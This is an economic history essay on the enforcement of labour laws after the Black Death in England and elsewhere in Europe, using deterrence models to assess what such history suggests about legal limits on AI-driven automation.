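# Can law hold back a labour market shock? The enforcement record since 1351 and AI automation

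## What these laws try to do and how their success is measured

Governments have often used law to hold back labour market shocks. To economists, a shock occurs when the supply of workers, or employers' demand for them, rises or falls sharply within a few years, changing pay and employment. Lawmakers have responded in two main ways.

Lawmakers imposed wage caps, or legal maximums on pay, when workers became scarce and expensive. The Statute of Labourers, which the English Parliament passed in 1351 after the Black Death, was a wage freeze, meaning it capped pay at earlier rates, in this case those of the mid-1340s. Lawmakers also passed anti-displacement laws to prevent or slow the loss of work to machines, software or cheaper rivals. An early example is the English act of 1551 against gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth.

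### Opposite shocks

The plague of 1348–9 killed around half the people of England. *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* (Bailey, 2025) puts the population at about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s and 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. Before the plague, England had too little work for its labourers. *The regulation of the rural market in waged labour in fourteenth-century England*, also by Bailey, cites an estimate that around 1300 an unskilled labourer needed at least 180 days' pay to buy the most basic basket of goods for a family of four, if he could find that many days' work.

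Afterwards employers had to compete for workers. Edward III's government issued an emergency ordinance in June 1349, two years before the statute. In the Ames Foundation's text of the ordinance, the government blames people who saw the "great scarcity of servants" and would not serve without "excessive wages". By 1351 the Commons were complaining that servants wanted two or three times what they had earned in 1346. The wage freeze served employers by holding pay below what they would otherwise have had to offer.

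A machine that does a worker's job has the opposite effect, lowering the value of labour. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, describe how the new machines of 1750–1850 took over work that weavers had done with their arms and legs and spinners with their hands. They see present-day automation as most similar to that episode because its developers aim to replace human thinking at work, beginning with pattern recognition and routine decisions. In both cases, a law that protects the worker has to restrain the employer.

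So the outcome of a wage freeze does not directly predict the outcome of a ban on machines. Schneider and Vipond also insist that past and present shocks must match in scale, because a forecast based on mild shocks will mislead however good the data are. The Black Death is easily large enough. Bailey calls it the greatest shock to the supply of labour in recorded history. It went in the wrong direction for a comparison with AI, but it does help answer the narrower question of whether officials can make very large numbers of people give up a gain.

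### When breaking the law pays

Enforcement is what officials and courts do to detect and punish breaches of a law. Compliance is the extent to which people obey it, whether or not anyone makes them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, connects the two by treating lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence when he expects more from it than he could get by using his time and money some other way. Let G be the gain from breaking the law instead of obeying it, p the probability of punishment, and F what the punishment costs the offender. For someone who cares only about the average outcome (economists call such a person risk neutral), breaking the law pays when

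G > p × F

Here F has to include any part of the gain that the offender must hand back.

*The Peasants' Revolt of 1381* (Dobson, 1970) includes an accusation from 1373 against three Lincolnshire mowers. They had allegedly taken 8 pence (8d.) an acre where the cap was 5d., and each had received 3 shillings and 4 pence (3s. 4d.) too much that year. At 12 pence to the shilling, each mower's gain G was 40d., or eight days' mowing at the legal rate. If a mower put his chance of punishment at one in four, the fine F had to exceed 160d., or one mark, to deter him. In 1374, an employer in the same county lured away a neighbour's servant for one mark a year plus food and some goods. The fine needed to deter one summer's overcharging would therefore have equalled a servant's cash wage for a year.

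Deterrence also depends somewhat on attitudes to risk. Doubling p while halving F leaves p × F unchanged, but on Becker's analysis it deters people who enjoy risk and encourages people who dislike it. Judges have commonly held that certainty of capture matters more than severity of punishment, which in Becker's terms implies that offenders like risk. If offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily, because police and courts cost money.

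Ashenfelter and Smith (1977), in *Compliance with the Minimum Wage Law*, a paper that reached print in 1979, carried this reasoning over to employers who pay less than the legal minimum. A minimum wage is a wage cap turned upside down, and the same sums apply. Chang and Ehrlich (1985), in *On the Economics of Compliance with the Minimum Wage Law*, corrected a slip in their algebra and drew out a result that matters for any law of this kind. Suppose that the minimum wage is M, that the employer pays only w, and that an employer who gets caught must pay k times the difference. The expected cost of an hour's labour is then

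w + p × k × (M − w)

and it exceeds M only if k is greater than 1/p. The size of the underpayment drops out altogether. An employer who merely has to repay what he withheld (k = 1) loses nothing by trying, however good the inspectors are.

Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, quantifies this using records of US federal investigations. Between 2015 and 2023, employers caught for the first time by the Department of Labor faced an average cost of $1.205 for each dollar of underpaid wages: the dollar itself, 19 cents in damages and 1.5 cents in fines. At that rate, complying is cheaper only if the employer expects a chance of detection above 83 per cent (1/1.205).

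The real chance of being caught is far lower. For fast food, Stansbury estimates that inspectors visit about 0.8 per cent of the big brands' outlets a year and find violations in 69 per cent of their targeted visits, while about 40 per cent of all outlets break the law. A violator's yearly risk is therefore 0.8 × 0.69 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.4 per cent. Over the three years for which workers can claim back pay, the risk is 4.2 per cent, so k would have to be about 24.

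Yet about 60 per cent of fast-food outlets had no violation when inspected at random, so the formula clearly misses something. Some of these employers presumably had little to gain from breaking the law, because they had to pay more than the minimum anyway to get staff. A legal limit is binding only where it differs from what the market would produce, so that someone loses by obeying it. Other employers worry about their reputation with customers, which Stansbury omits from the calculation, or find that better-paid staff work harder and stay longer. Some people obey the law because it is the law. The formula is better at predicting which way compliance will move when one of its terms changes than how much compliance there will be.

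G grows with the distance between the legal rate and the market rate. A bigger shock widens that gap, so the temptation to break the law is greatest when lawmakers most want obedience. After the plague, both sides gained from an illegal bargain, since the mower earned an extra 3d. an acre and the employer got his hay in. Under a ban on machines, G is the saving in labour costs, and it rises whenever somebody improves the machine.

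F includes more than fines. Becker points out that prison also stops people from offending while they are inside, but it is a poor tool in a labour shortage because a ploughman in gaol cannot work. The US Department of Labor can embargo goods that underpaid workers made, which may cost a firm many times more than a fine, and the threat leads firms further up the supply chain to watch their subcontractors. By Stansbury's count, the department uses this power in 43 per cent of its cases in the garment trades and in almost none elsewhere. A very high F can also lower p, because some workers keep quiet about underpayment for fear of losing their jobs if the firm is punished.

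### Who is willing to report

Inspectors cannot watch every workplace, so p depends largely on people who see a breach and decide to report it. About half of the US Department of Labor's wage investigations start with a complaint, but Stansbury cites an estimate that the department receives one complaint for every 130 violations of the overtime rules. Many workers do not know that their pay is illegal, or have no records to prove it. Others fear dismissal or the immigration authorities, or just find another job. A worker who believes the job would not exist at the legal wage may also agree with the employer to hide the breach.

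A wage cap in a labour shortage makes that last case the normal one. The 1351 statute relied on constables and bailiffs, who had to swear to give the king's justices the names of offenders, and on presentment, an accusation made under oath by an unpaid jury of local people. The worker and the employer had both profited from the offence, so the person with a grievance was usually a third party, such as Walter Hardegray, the Lincolnshire man whose servant left him in 1374 for a mark a year. Bailey adds that many lords were themselves paying above the legal rate, though few such employers came before the justices. A lord who did so had little reason to denounce his neighbours.

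Anti-displacement laws ought to do better in this respect. The injured party is the worker, who is often beside the machine and, once dismissed, has no job to lose by complaining. But the worker has to know the law and know that the machine, rather than a fall in trade, caused the dismissal.

When many people break a law at once, the same few officials face more offenders, so the risk to each offender falls and further disobedience becomes safer.

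### What the evidence can show

The number of prosecutions in a year is roughly the number of breaches multiplied by the chance that each one reaches a court, and historians can see only the number of prosecutions. A high number may mean zealous justices or mass disobedience. In Cheshire the courts pursued offenders against the statute in waves through the 1350s and 1360s, but cases dropped sharply in the 1370s. It is more likely that officials had largely given up than that people had begun to obey, because Bailey finds that money wages in England rose by over half between the early 1340s and the early 1370s, and a carpenter's day rate rose from 3d. to 4.3d.

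A count of zero prosecutions is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that people obeyed the law or that nobody enforced it. In 1363 Parliament prescribed what carters, ploughmen and shepherds might wear. Historians have found no sign that any court enforced the rules, but no one takes this as evidence that ploughmen obeyed them. Parliament had made no arrangements for policing the act, and repealed it in 1365.

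Lost records make enforcement harder to measure. Few rolls survive from the sessions of the royal justices, who did most of the enforcing, but many survive from the manor courts, which local lords ran. Historians used to find a few labour cases in manor rolls and assume there were many more. Bailey also counted the rolls that had none. Of eight manors with a good run of records after 1350, seven had no presentments under the statute. The eighth, Brandon in Suffolk, presented 13 people in half a century for leaving at harvest, 11 of them in a single case in 1396.

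Scholars had already misjudged the years before the plague by collecting only positive examples. They repeatedly cited the historian W. O. Ault for the view that English villages were fixing harvest wages long before 1348. Bailey went back through Ault's publications and found no pre-plague by-law that did so. The by-laws behind the claim reserved gleaning, the gathering of leftover grain, for the old, the sick and children by excluding anyone fit to earn a penny a day and food as a reaper.

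Prosecutions can also show what people earned, because an accusation often includes the sum paid. Penn and Dyer (1990) used evidence from the enforcement of the labour laws in this way in *Wages and earnings in late medieval England*. But these were wages that somebody had objected to, so they were probably higher than most.

Series of ordinary wages avoid that bias but have other problems. Nominal wages are pay in money; real wages are what that pay will buy. A cap acts on the nominal wage, which is hard to observe when much of the pay is not money. *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024) shows that English farm workers received most of their pay in kind until the late fourteenth century. A cash wage can stay flat while meals and grain allowances grow. This is also an obvious method of evasion, which means escaping a law's purpose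 by breaking it secretly or by rearranging the deal. A flat wage does not prove that a cap worked, because money wages can move slowly without any law. Munro's *Wage Stickiness, Monetary Changes, and Real Incomes in Late-Medieval England* discusses how slowly they moved over long periods, especially downwards.

A wage series cannot show what would have happened without the law. The 1351 statute failed in its aim of keeping pay at the rates of 1346, but it may still have slowed the rise. Claridge and colleagues date the dramatic increase in wages only to the 1370s, decades after the plague, and argue that employers' power in the labour market explains most of the delay. Wage data alone cannot show how much of that power came from the statute.

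A before-and-after comparison mixes the law's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the same years, which in England included fresh outbreaks of plague in 1361–2, 1369 and 1375. Researchers do better when they can add a place that had no such law. If wages rose by 50 per cent under a cap and by 80 per cent in a similar region without one, the cap held them down by about 30 percentage points, provided that wages in the two regions would otherwise have moved together. American states have different penalties, which allows comparisons of this sort, and Stansbury cites evidence from them that higher penalties reduce violations. The 1351 statute covered every English county, so any such comparison has to use other countries, where it is much harder to believe that wages would otherwise have moved in step with England's.

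Laws that failed are more likely to be remembered, because failure leaves more written evidence than quiet obedience does. A third of the parliaments between 1351 and 1400 discussed the labour laws, and the chronicler Henry Knighton wrote that servants served their masters worse after the statute than before. Dobson notes that nearly all contemporaries thought the laws a complete failure, but the historian Bertha Putnam, who studied the prosecutions of the 1350s in detail, judged them efficient and to some extent successful.

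The distortion is probably worse for machines. Schneider and Vipond observe that before modern economic growth, fear of displacement often created political barriers to new technology. Where such a barrier held, nobody lost work to the machine or rioted over it, so these cases are much harder to find than the famous ones where the law failed. A collection of well-known cases is therefore likely to make the law look weaker than it was.

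## England's wage freeze after the Black Death, 1349–1400

Edward III's council issued the Ordinance of Labourers on 18 June 1349, when the plague was still killing people in the north and east of England and the harvest was weeks away. Parliament could not meet until February 1351, by which time the Commons were complaining that workers ignored the ordinance. Parliament then added the Statute of Labourers. Putnam, in *The Enforcement of the Statutes of Labourers* (1908), points out that the statute supplemented the ordinance rather than replacing it. Together the two laws controlled pay and contracts, imposed a duty to work and restricted movement.

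### The four controls

The ordinance froze wages at the rates customary in 1346–7 or the few years before. The 1351 statute set specific sums for many of these rates. *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*, in Dobson's translation, gives a haymaker 1d. a day, a mower 5d. an acre, a master carpenter 3d. a day and any other carpenter 2d. Reapers could have 2d. in the first week of August and 3d. in the second. These were maximums, and a district that had paid less had to go on paying less. Workers could not ask for food or any other favour on top, and employers could not offer it.

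Where farm servants had usually received part of their pay in wheat, the employer could now choose to give them either the wheat or 10d. a bushel. If wheat was selling at 14d., he could pay 10d. and keep the bushel. Craftsmen had to sell shoes, saddles and similar goods at the old prices, but sellers of food had only to keep their prices "reasonable". Putnam counts this difference as one of the better arguments against the government, because the law tied a worker's pay, but not the price of his bread, to the 1340s.

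The contract clause applied mainly to ploughmen, carters, shepherds and other servants. Employers had to hire them by the year or another customary term, not by the day. Labourers looking for work had to bring their tools to a market town and agree terms in public. A worker who left before the term ended without good reason or permission could go to prison, and an employer who took him on also broke the law. Bailey explains that employers had previously needed a sealed document to sue over a broken agreement in the royal courts, but under the new laws a spoken agreement was enough. The change also helped some workers, who could now defend themselves by showing that the employer had not paid them.

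Compulsory service was new. Any able-bodied man or woman under sixty, free or serf, who had no trade and too little land to live on, had to work at the old wage for any employer who asked. Lords had first claim to the labour of their own tenants but could keep only as many as they needed. The council also banned giving alms to beggars who were fit to work.

The mobility clause barred workers from leaving their home village for the summer if they could work there at the legal rate. Parliament exempted people from Staffordshire, Lancashire, Derbyshire and the Welsh and Scottish borders, who had always travelled to other counties for the August harvest.

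Workers had to swear twice a year to obey these rules. Those who refused went into the stocks for three days or more, and every village had to build a set by Whitsun 1351. Anyone who broke the oath faced 40 days in prison, and three months for a second offence.

### Fines that lowered taxes

The council appointed justices of labourers to enforce the wage freeze. These royal judges sat in each county at least four times a year, and Putnam lists 671 of them for the years 1349–59. They depended on constables and juries to name offenders, but few people had any reason to do so under a wage cap, so the council gave whole villages a share of the fines.

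Edward was then collecting the tenth and fifteenth, a tax on movable goods for which every place owed a fixed amount. By January 1350 the council had ordered that money taken back from overpaid workers should count towards that amount. The Commons went further when they granted a new three-year tax in early 1352, making it a condition that every kind of fine under the labour laws should go towards paying it.

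At the end of their sessions the justices added up the fines, and their salaries came out of the total. Sworn representatives from each part of the county then reported which places were poorest, and a committee divided the remaining money accordingly. The tax collectors gathered the fines and took from each village only the tax it owed beyond its share. Bradfield in Essex owed 44s. 3d. in tax and received a share of 40s., although its own workers had paid only about 30s. in fines.

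Putnam found that, across the country, the tax for 1352–4 came to £114,767 and the fines credited against it to £7,748, or just under 7 per cent. Adding salaries and unpaid arrears, she puts the total fines at over £10,000. The relief was very uneven. The fines covered half the tax in two of the 135 county accounts and a third in seven, but about half of the accounts have no figure for fines.

Collectors stole some of the missing money. In 46 accounts they swore that the justices had never given them a list of fines, but the Exchequer repeatedly found that they had received the list, collected the money and kept it. In 1351 an Essex jury accused Edmund de Northtoft, a tax collector there, of extorting large sums from labourers the year before and keeping the money.

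The scheme also failed wherever a town could not keep what it raised. At Colchester the royal justices imposed fines of £84 7s. 7d. in 1352, but the town's tax was only about £26. The local collectors raised roughly a third of the fines, enough to cover the tax, and refused to collect the rest, which would have gone to poorer places.

Even so, Putnam thinks that pressure from taxpayers made the justices hold their sessions regularly, and that enforcement was probably never so thorough again. Bailey likewise attributes the laws' early success mainly to the tax relief. The relief ended when the three-year tax ran out at Michaelmas 1354, and new fines went to the king. When Parliament granted another such tax in 1357, it used money from different penalties to offset it. The separate commissions of justices of labourers ended in 1359, and in the 1360s the justices of the peace, who were local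 gentry and townsmen, took over their work. Bailey dates the decline in the laws' effectiveness to about the same time. Plague returned in 1361, though, so the loss of the tax relief cannot explain everything that followed.

### Where the courts enforced the laws and where they did not

Putnam worked mainly from manuscripts in London: eighteen rolls of the justices' sessions, the tax accounts and the records of the central courts. She found that the justices dealt with nearly every clause, but accusations of taking excessive wages or prices outnumbered all the others combined. The accused came from almost every manual trade and included many women, especially spinners, brewers and farm workers. Employers were accused much less often.

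She also noticed that constables tended to report either that all the labourers in their district were obeying the law or that all were breaking it. Obedience can hardly have varied that sharply between districts, so these reports are better evidence about the constables than about the workers. Poos (1983), in *The Social Context of Statute of Labourers Enforcement*, mentions a village representative in Lincolnshire who was too intimidated to give evidence to a jury. He also found a strikingly long delay in Essex between an offence and the collection of the fine. Someone had crossed out several names on one Yorkshire list of fines and added the Latin word for "dead".

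Bailey has collected the surviving figures for presentments in the royal courts, which show what local juries chose to report.

| Offence | Cheshire, 1356–9 | Suffolk, 1361–4, and Norfolk, 1375–8 | Lincolnshire, 1360–75 | Lincolnshire, 1381–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking excessive wages | 58 (72%) | 468 (68%) | 57 (29%) | 43 (25%) |
| Charging excessive prices | 2 (2%) | 125 (18%) | 48 (24%) | 5 (3%) |
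| Luring away workers | 3 (4%) | 27 (4%) | 12 (6%) | 21 (12%) |
| Breaking a contract | 0 | 51 (7%) | 32 (16%) | 66 (39%) |
| Leaving the county, mainly at harvest | 18 (22%) | 12 (2%) | 48 (25%), including refusals to serve | 36 (21%) |
| Refusing compulsory service | 0 | 10 (1%) | counted in the row above | none recorded |

By the end of the century, Lincolnshire juries had largely turned from pay to broken contracts. The shift may not have been national, because records survive from only a small share of the courts that sat, and Lincolnshire is the only county with figures for both halves of the period.

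The courts of lords and towns could also have punished offenders, but seven of the eight manors Bailey examined had no presentments under the statute. He had deliberately chosen manors where presentments were more likely, mostly those of powerful lords who hired labour to farm their own land. An earlier sample of five manors gave almost the same result. The best counterexample is Thornbury in Gloucestershire, where the manor court elected eight men in July 1351 to watch for offenders. By the end of the year they had accused three people of taking too much pay and three of leaving at harvest.

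Towns relied on hired labour even more than manors did. Colchester's own court records for 12 full years between 1350 and 1379 contain five cases under the labour laws. Two men paid 2s. each for excessive weekly wages, and another paid 2s. for leaving town at harvest against the bailiffs' orders. One accusation of overcharging went no further, and a woman named Agnes agreed to serve a clerk until Michaelmas. The royal justices' £84 7s. 7d. in 1352 equalled more than 840 fines of 2s. The town court readily punished illegal ale-selling, rowdy taverns and wandering about at night.

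Private lawsuits followed a different pattern. Employers could sue runaway servants, or whoever had hired them, in the Court of Common Pleas at Westminster. Bailey cites Nicholas Amor's counts of labour suits in one law term every five years: 61 in 1355, 203 in 1360, 272 in 1365, 206 in 1370 and 241 in 1375. Amor (2025) extends the count to 1400 in *Labour Litigation in the Court of Common Pleas in the Fourteenth Century* and finds a peak of 303 in 1380. Of the 1,981 suits he read, all but 28 were about broken contracts.

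This is the pattern to expect if enforcement depends on who has a grievance. Nobody present was hurt when a mower took 8d. an acre, but an employer whose ploughman left in October had lost something and would pay to sue. The suits probably did more to frighten workers than to compensate employers. Fewer than one in ten seem to have gone beyond the first entry in the roll, and the courts hardly ever recorded a large award. One exception was the case of John Dytton, a Suffolk parson who had taken on three ploughmen from Huntingdonshire in 1367 and had to pay their previous employer 20 marks (about £13) to get out of the Fleet prison.

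Workers who contested a case did better with judges than with juries. In 17 cases that judges decided, mostly on points of law, Putnam counts 13 in favour of the worker or the new employer. In the 14 cases that reached a jury verdict, she finds none explicitly in favour of a worker. Amor notes that the jurors were mostly minor gentry and leading villagers or townsmen, who employed people themselves.

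Putnam estimated that the Common Pleas received about 8,400 labour suits between 1351 and 1377. Amor scaled up from a sample by the length of the rolls and got 20,311. His figure includes duplicates, because clerks often entered the same case again in a later term. In Suffolk, 46 entries over two terms in 1360 were for 37 separate suits. The same rate of repetition nationally would reduce his total to about 16,300, and entries repeated over three or four terms would reduce it further. The corrected total would probably still be well above Putnam's and, with just over 10,000 parishes in England, amount to more than one suit per parish in a generation.

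### What a fine was worth

Bailey's figures show a carpenter's daily rate rising from 3d. in the early 1340s to 4.3d. in the early 1370s. Suppose that a master carpenter worked 200 days a year. His gain from ignoring the law was then

G = (4.3 − 3) × 200 = 260d.

The Colchester court's usual fine was 2s. (24d.). It would have taken about eleven such fines a year to deter a worker who gained 260d. a year from illegal wages. The justices normally sat four times a year, so if they had caught him at every session, he would have paid 96d. and kept 164d.

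The result depends heavily on the gap between the market wage and the legal rate. At a market rate of 3.5d. the gain would have been only 100d., and four fines would have nearly wiped it out. So while the gap was small, the justices had some chance of holding down a carpenter's wage if they caught him almost every time.

The justices often took the "excess", the difference between the legal wage and the actual one, instead of a fixed fine. Under the stricter ordinance of 1349, as Putnam reads it, a farm worker who took too much and an employer who paid it each owed double the overpayment, and a lord owed treble. When the council turned the money over to the taxpayers, it reduced the penalty to the overpayment alone. In the previous section's formula, k fell from 2 to 1, and with k at 1 a worker loses nothing by trying for a higher wage. The Commons later asked the king to double the penalty,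 and he refused. Fines were not much harsher, because the justices often set them at exactly the overpayment, although they sometimes took both the fine and the excess.

Prison should have been a stronger deterrent, but a carpenter who spent a quarter of the year in gaol and worked the other 150 days at 4.3d. would still have earned 645d., against 600d. for a full year at the legal rate. The misery of a medieval gaol and the humiliation of the stocks must have frightened many people more than this arithmetic suggests. But gaol also deprived employers of workers. In 1350 Essex was so short of labour that the government had to restrain the collectors there, who were imprisoning labourers who had already spent the money.

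The fines were a small burden overall. If one person in five worked for wages that the laws capped, fines of £10,000 over three years came to about 1½d. per worker per year, or half a day's pay for a master carpenter. The burden was heavier in places like Colchester, where the justices imposed heavy fines in a single year. Still, the low average supports the historian Chris Given-Wilson's view, quoted by Amor, that many labourers saw "more to be gained from breaking the law and paying the penalty".

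In 1361 Parliament made imprisonment without bail the only penalty for workers who broke their contracts, although it may have relaxed the rule a year later. Village constables had to enforce the rule against people they lived among. Amor found constables at Haddenham in Cambridgeshire accused of letting a servant out on bail, and a bailiff accused of freeing a labourer who had refused to serve. People at the time suspected bribery, but some officials were probably afraid, or sorry for a neighbour. An Essex group broke into the stocks to free a mower, and a court accused a man in Huntingdonshire of smashing the stocks at night and throwing them into a ditch.

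### Getting round the rules

The simplest way to evade the law was to leave the money wage alone and give workers extra food and drink. Many lords did this, though the statute forbade it, so the true rise in pay was probably larger than the carpenter's 43 per cent.

Workers also avoided yearly contracts. Parliament had banned daily hiring for ploughmen and other servants, but it had to allow it for haymaking, harvest and building, and it set legal day rates for those jobs. Poos notes that a worker could earn more than the legal yearly wage in a fairly small number of days at these rates. A worker who refused yearly service could therefore escape the freeze without breaking the wage clause.

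Workers who did agree to serve a year often left early. The length of service is known in 48 of Amor's cases, and in nearly 60 per cent of those the worker had left within two months. Workers who stayed the full term would not appear in these records. The shepherd John Gamen left an employer near Norwich after six days in 1363. He told the court that this employer had forced him into service while he was under contract to someone else. In almost 200 of the suits two of the parties shared a surname, and many of these runaways had probably gone home to work for their families.

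Workers could find a new job without travelling far. Penn and Dyer found in their study of the labour-law cases that workers travelled a little less than seven miles on average. In Amor's sample, more than 60 per cent had gone less than ten kilometres. In London, however, 60 per cent of recorded workers came from more than 50 kilometres away.

Workers could escape the law by moving a short distance because nobody kept track of them between districts. In their 1376 petition, reproduced from Dobson's book in the University of Missouri–St. Louis's *Contemporary Complaints about "Strivings against the statute"*, the Commons complain that servants run off as soon as a master offers them the legal wage, that new employers take them in at high pay, and that outlawing them is useless because nobody can find them. As a result, they say, masters no longer dare to challenge their servants and "give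 them whatever they wish to ask", an admission that the men asking for stricter enforcement were breaking the law themselves.

### Why the freeze failed

Bailey offers several reasons. The council wrote the ordinance as an emergency measure to hold wages still during the largest fall in the labour supply on record. Hired work made up about a third of the country's productive labour when the plague came, and it was almost unregulated. The government had very few officials and depended on unpaid local men. His own addition to these familiar points is that employers disagreed among themselves about the laws.

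The lack of officials is a weaker explanation than it looks, because lords already had courts that met regularly and fined people for small offences, and some of their stewards were also royal justices. Lords could have used these courts to enforce the statute at little extra cost, but on nearly every manor Bailey examined, they did not.

That silence is Bailey's main evidence that employers were divided. He argues that a united employing class would have used every court it had. Historians had usually held that the labour laws did unite lords, merchants and better-off peasants against the workers. Bailey also cites Parliament's quick reversal of its 1363 rules on workers' clothing as a sign that the elite disagreed about how far the state should interfere in ordinary lives. The lawsuits partly support him. Most of the employers who went to the Common Pleas were gentry, parish clergy and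 small religious houses, and Amor found only two great nobles among them. Great lords could more easily outbid their neighbours, and Dobson thought that wage restraint served smaller landlords at the great lords' expense.

Some of the empty manor rolls from 1352–4 may have another explanation. In those years only fines from the royal courts reduced a village's tax, so a jury had good reason to save its accusations for the royal justices. This does not explain the empty rolls of the next four decades. Bailey himself says he cannot tell whether local employers disliked the laws or agreed with them but feared the trouble they would cause.

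The argument that united employers would have made the laws work also has a gap. An employer gains from a wage cap when his neighbours obey it, but at harvest he gains still more if they obey and he quietly pays a little extra. Every employer in a county could therefore sincerely support the freeze and still break it. The parish clergy did something like this. Parsons and vicars brought 73 of the suits in Amor's sample, and they were also the group other employers most often accused of taking in runaways. Even the Archbishop of Canterbury, who capped priests' pay in 1350, had to reissue the order in 1362, when it was only symbolic.

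The wage freeze probably failed mainly because legal pay was so far below market pay. Even with every employer's full support, justices who held four sessions a year and imposed fines of a few shillings could not have made 3d. attractive to a carpenter who could get 4.3d. Disagreement and self-interest among employers help to explain why nobody raised the penalties or the number of accusations enough to close that gap.

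### Did it slow wages down in the 1350s?

Nobody disputes that pay rose above the legal rates, but Putnam argued that the laws still kept wages for about ten years "at a lower level than would have resulted" from free competition. She based this on the effort that went into enforcement: the regular sessions, the justices' salaries, the sums collected and the work of the higher courts. She admitted that there was no way to prove what wages would have been without the laws.

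Enforcement effort does not prove that the law worked, and the fines were tiny compared with what workers stood to gain. Still, her claim is reasonable for the early 1350s, when villages profited from reporting offenders and the gap between legal and market pay may still have been narrow enough for fines to matter. It is weaker for the end of the decade, after the tax relief had ended. Bailey accepts only a short period of success in the first half of the 1350s.

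Wages could also have risen slowly for the other reasons given in the previous section, above all employers' power in the labour market. The labour laws, serfdom and custom all contributed to that power. The best available check on how much the laws added is to compare wages after the plague in countries with different laws.

Given-Wilson counts the laws as a success of another kind, because they persuaded enough ordinary people that new forms of social control were necessary. Bailey thinks they had lasting effects on employment contracts and on the state's power to regulate work. But the council and Parliament had aimed to return wages to their 1346 level.

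### The revolt of 1381

In June 1381 rebels from Essex and Kent marched on London. People rose in many other places too, and the risings in Suffolk were among the most violent. The immediate cause was a poll tax, but historians have long suspected that the labour laws contributed. The rebels demanded that nobody should have to serve another except "at his own will" and under a proper agreement, which would have ended compulsory service. In William Langland's poem *Piers Plowman*, written in these decades, a labourer curses the king and his council for making laws that hurt working men.

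Amor's higher count of lawsuits makes the connection more plausible, since by 1381 most people probably knew someone whom an employer had sued. He also looked at which employers had sued in Suffolk, the county with the most cases up to 1380. Six members of Parliament, six men who were or became justices of the peace, at least six jurors and a justice of labourers had brought nearly a fifth of the county's suits. During the rising, the Suffolk rebels attacked justices and jurors and killed some of them.

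Some of the evidence used to link the statute to the revolt of 1381 does not hold up. One study of Brandon in Suffolk cited 18 cases under the statute to show that tension had built up between the lord and his peasants before the revolt. Bailey checked the dates and found that only four of the cases came before 1381, all of them in the 1360s. Serfdom was a separate grievance, and possibly a greater one. In 1377 the Commons warned of a rising like the French one of 1358, but their petition was about serfs refusing to do unpaid work for their lords and did not mention wages.

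The revolt's effect on enforcement seems clearer than any part enforcement played in causing the revolt. Labour suits in the Common Pleas fell from 303 in the winter term of 1380 to 167 in the same term of 1385, and those from Suffolk fell from 27 to 7. Amor considers whether employers had moved their cases to local courts, but those courts were already hearing such cases in the 1370s. Falling grain prices are a better rival explanation. From the later 1370s many landowners rented out land they had farmed themselves, so they needed fewer ploughmen and had fewer servants to lose.

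The timing suggests that fear played a part too. The national count was already down to 252 in the autumn term of 1381, a few months after the rising, even though that term's roll was longer than the one for early 1380. In 1388 Parliament revised the labour laws to focus on vagrants and workers who left their districts. Suits in the Common Pleas recovered a little, to 195 in the winter term of 1390, then fell to 153 by 1400.

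## The same shortage under other laws: France, Spain, Florence and the Low Countries

The plague killed workers across most of western Europe. Some governments passed harsher labour laws than England's, some dropped theirs within three years, and a few never passed any. Cohn (2007) compared these laws in *After the Black Death* and found little pattern. These places still offer a rough control group for the English wage freeze, though they differed from England in many other ways.

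Provence acted first, in October 1348, eight months before the English ordinance. Its law set seasonal wages for farm and craft work and maximum prices for twelve kinds of shoe and different cuts of meat.

### France

King John II issued his law in February 1351, the same month that the English Parliament met to pass its statute. The French law had 252 items, compared with seven in the English one, but covered only the region around Paris. It dealt mainly with craftsmen, traders and notaries, while the English law fell hardest on farm workers. Two items tried to increase the supply of labour instead of capping its price, by letting people practise a trade in Paris without a master's permission and letting masters take on more apprentices.

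Cohn describes the law as freezing masons' pay at pre-plague rates, while other historians read it as allowing a third more. The masons ignored it on either reading. The historian Bronisław Geremek found that the pay of masons working on Saint-Jacques, a Paris hospital, rose fourfold between 1351 and 1355, to three times even the higher limit.

But these masons probably make the law look weaker than it was. Rivière (2022) points out in *Regulating Work, Wages, and Time in the Craft Institutions of Medieval Normandy* that Geremek himself treated building as an exception among the Paris crafts, because some stages of construction suddenly needed many more workers. The French crown was also debasing its coins by putting less silver into each one, so part of the rise only reflected the coins' lower value.

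In 1354 John tried again with a law against idleness that ordered labourers to be at the usual hiring places before sunrise. *After the Black Death* (Cohn 2020), a later summary for the Economic History Society, lists the Paris region among the places that abandoned their laws almost at once, but the 1354 law suggests that the king persisted a little longer.

### Spain

In 1349, Pedro IV of Aragon required everyone except the old, the sick and children under 12 to work from dawn to dusk. His officials set separate wage rates for men, women and children, and fixed scribes' pay at a penny per 40-line page. The only penalty was a fine of at most one or two months' wages.

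That was a heavy fine by English standards, but probably not heavy enough to deter workers. If a worker in Aragon could earn 43 per cent more than the legal rate, as English carpenters did by the early 1370s, he would gain about five months' legal pay over a year. The courts would have had to fine him the maximum three times a year to deter him. Pedro repealed the laws in 1352. In Valencia he had been too weak to impose any, and the towns there set their own rates.

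Castile's laws of 1351 threatened workers with up to 60 lashes, though town craftsmen could pay a fine instead. Rural labourers had to bring their own food and work where and when their lords told them to. Flogging avoids two drawbacks of the English penalties, because it punishes a worker who can't pay a fine and returns him to the fields much sooner than prison does.

The Castilian laws lasted for decades, but in 1369 the government renewed them with wage and price caps 50 per cent higher. If the new rates roughly matched what employers were already paying, whipping had held wages down no better than fines had in England, although a weaker coinage may explain some of the increase. Raising the caps at least made the law easier to obey. The English Parliament left its 1351 rates unchanged for nearly forty years, while market pay moved further away from them.

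### Florence

Florence mostly did not restrict the wages of its city workers. The wool guild, whose members employed many of them, set up a committee to raise wages. The city's grain officials did cap the pay of stable boys, wet nurses, maids and apprentices, but Cohn knows of no prosecution under their rules in the extensive court records.

In the countryside, however, the city councils passed a law "against labourers" in August 1349, which set a fine of 100 lire for anyone who left a citizen's farm without permission. In 1364, the first year for which tax records allow an estimate, the average household in the rich plain near the city owned property worth 52 lire. Few peasants could have paid the fine, so in practice the penalty was exile. The councils re-enacted the law several times up to 1363 and soon aimed it mainly at sharecroppers, who farmed a citizen's land for part of the crop.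 From 1355 the law treated a labourer who neglected a citizen's fields as a rebel, which usually meant death and the loss of all his property.

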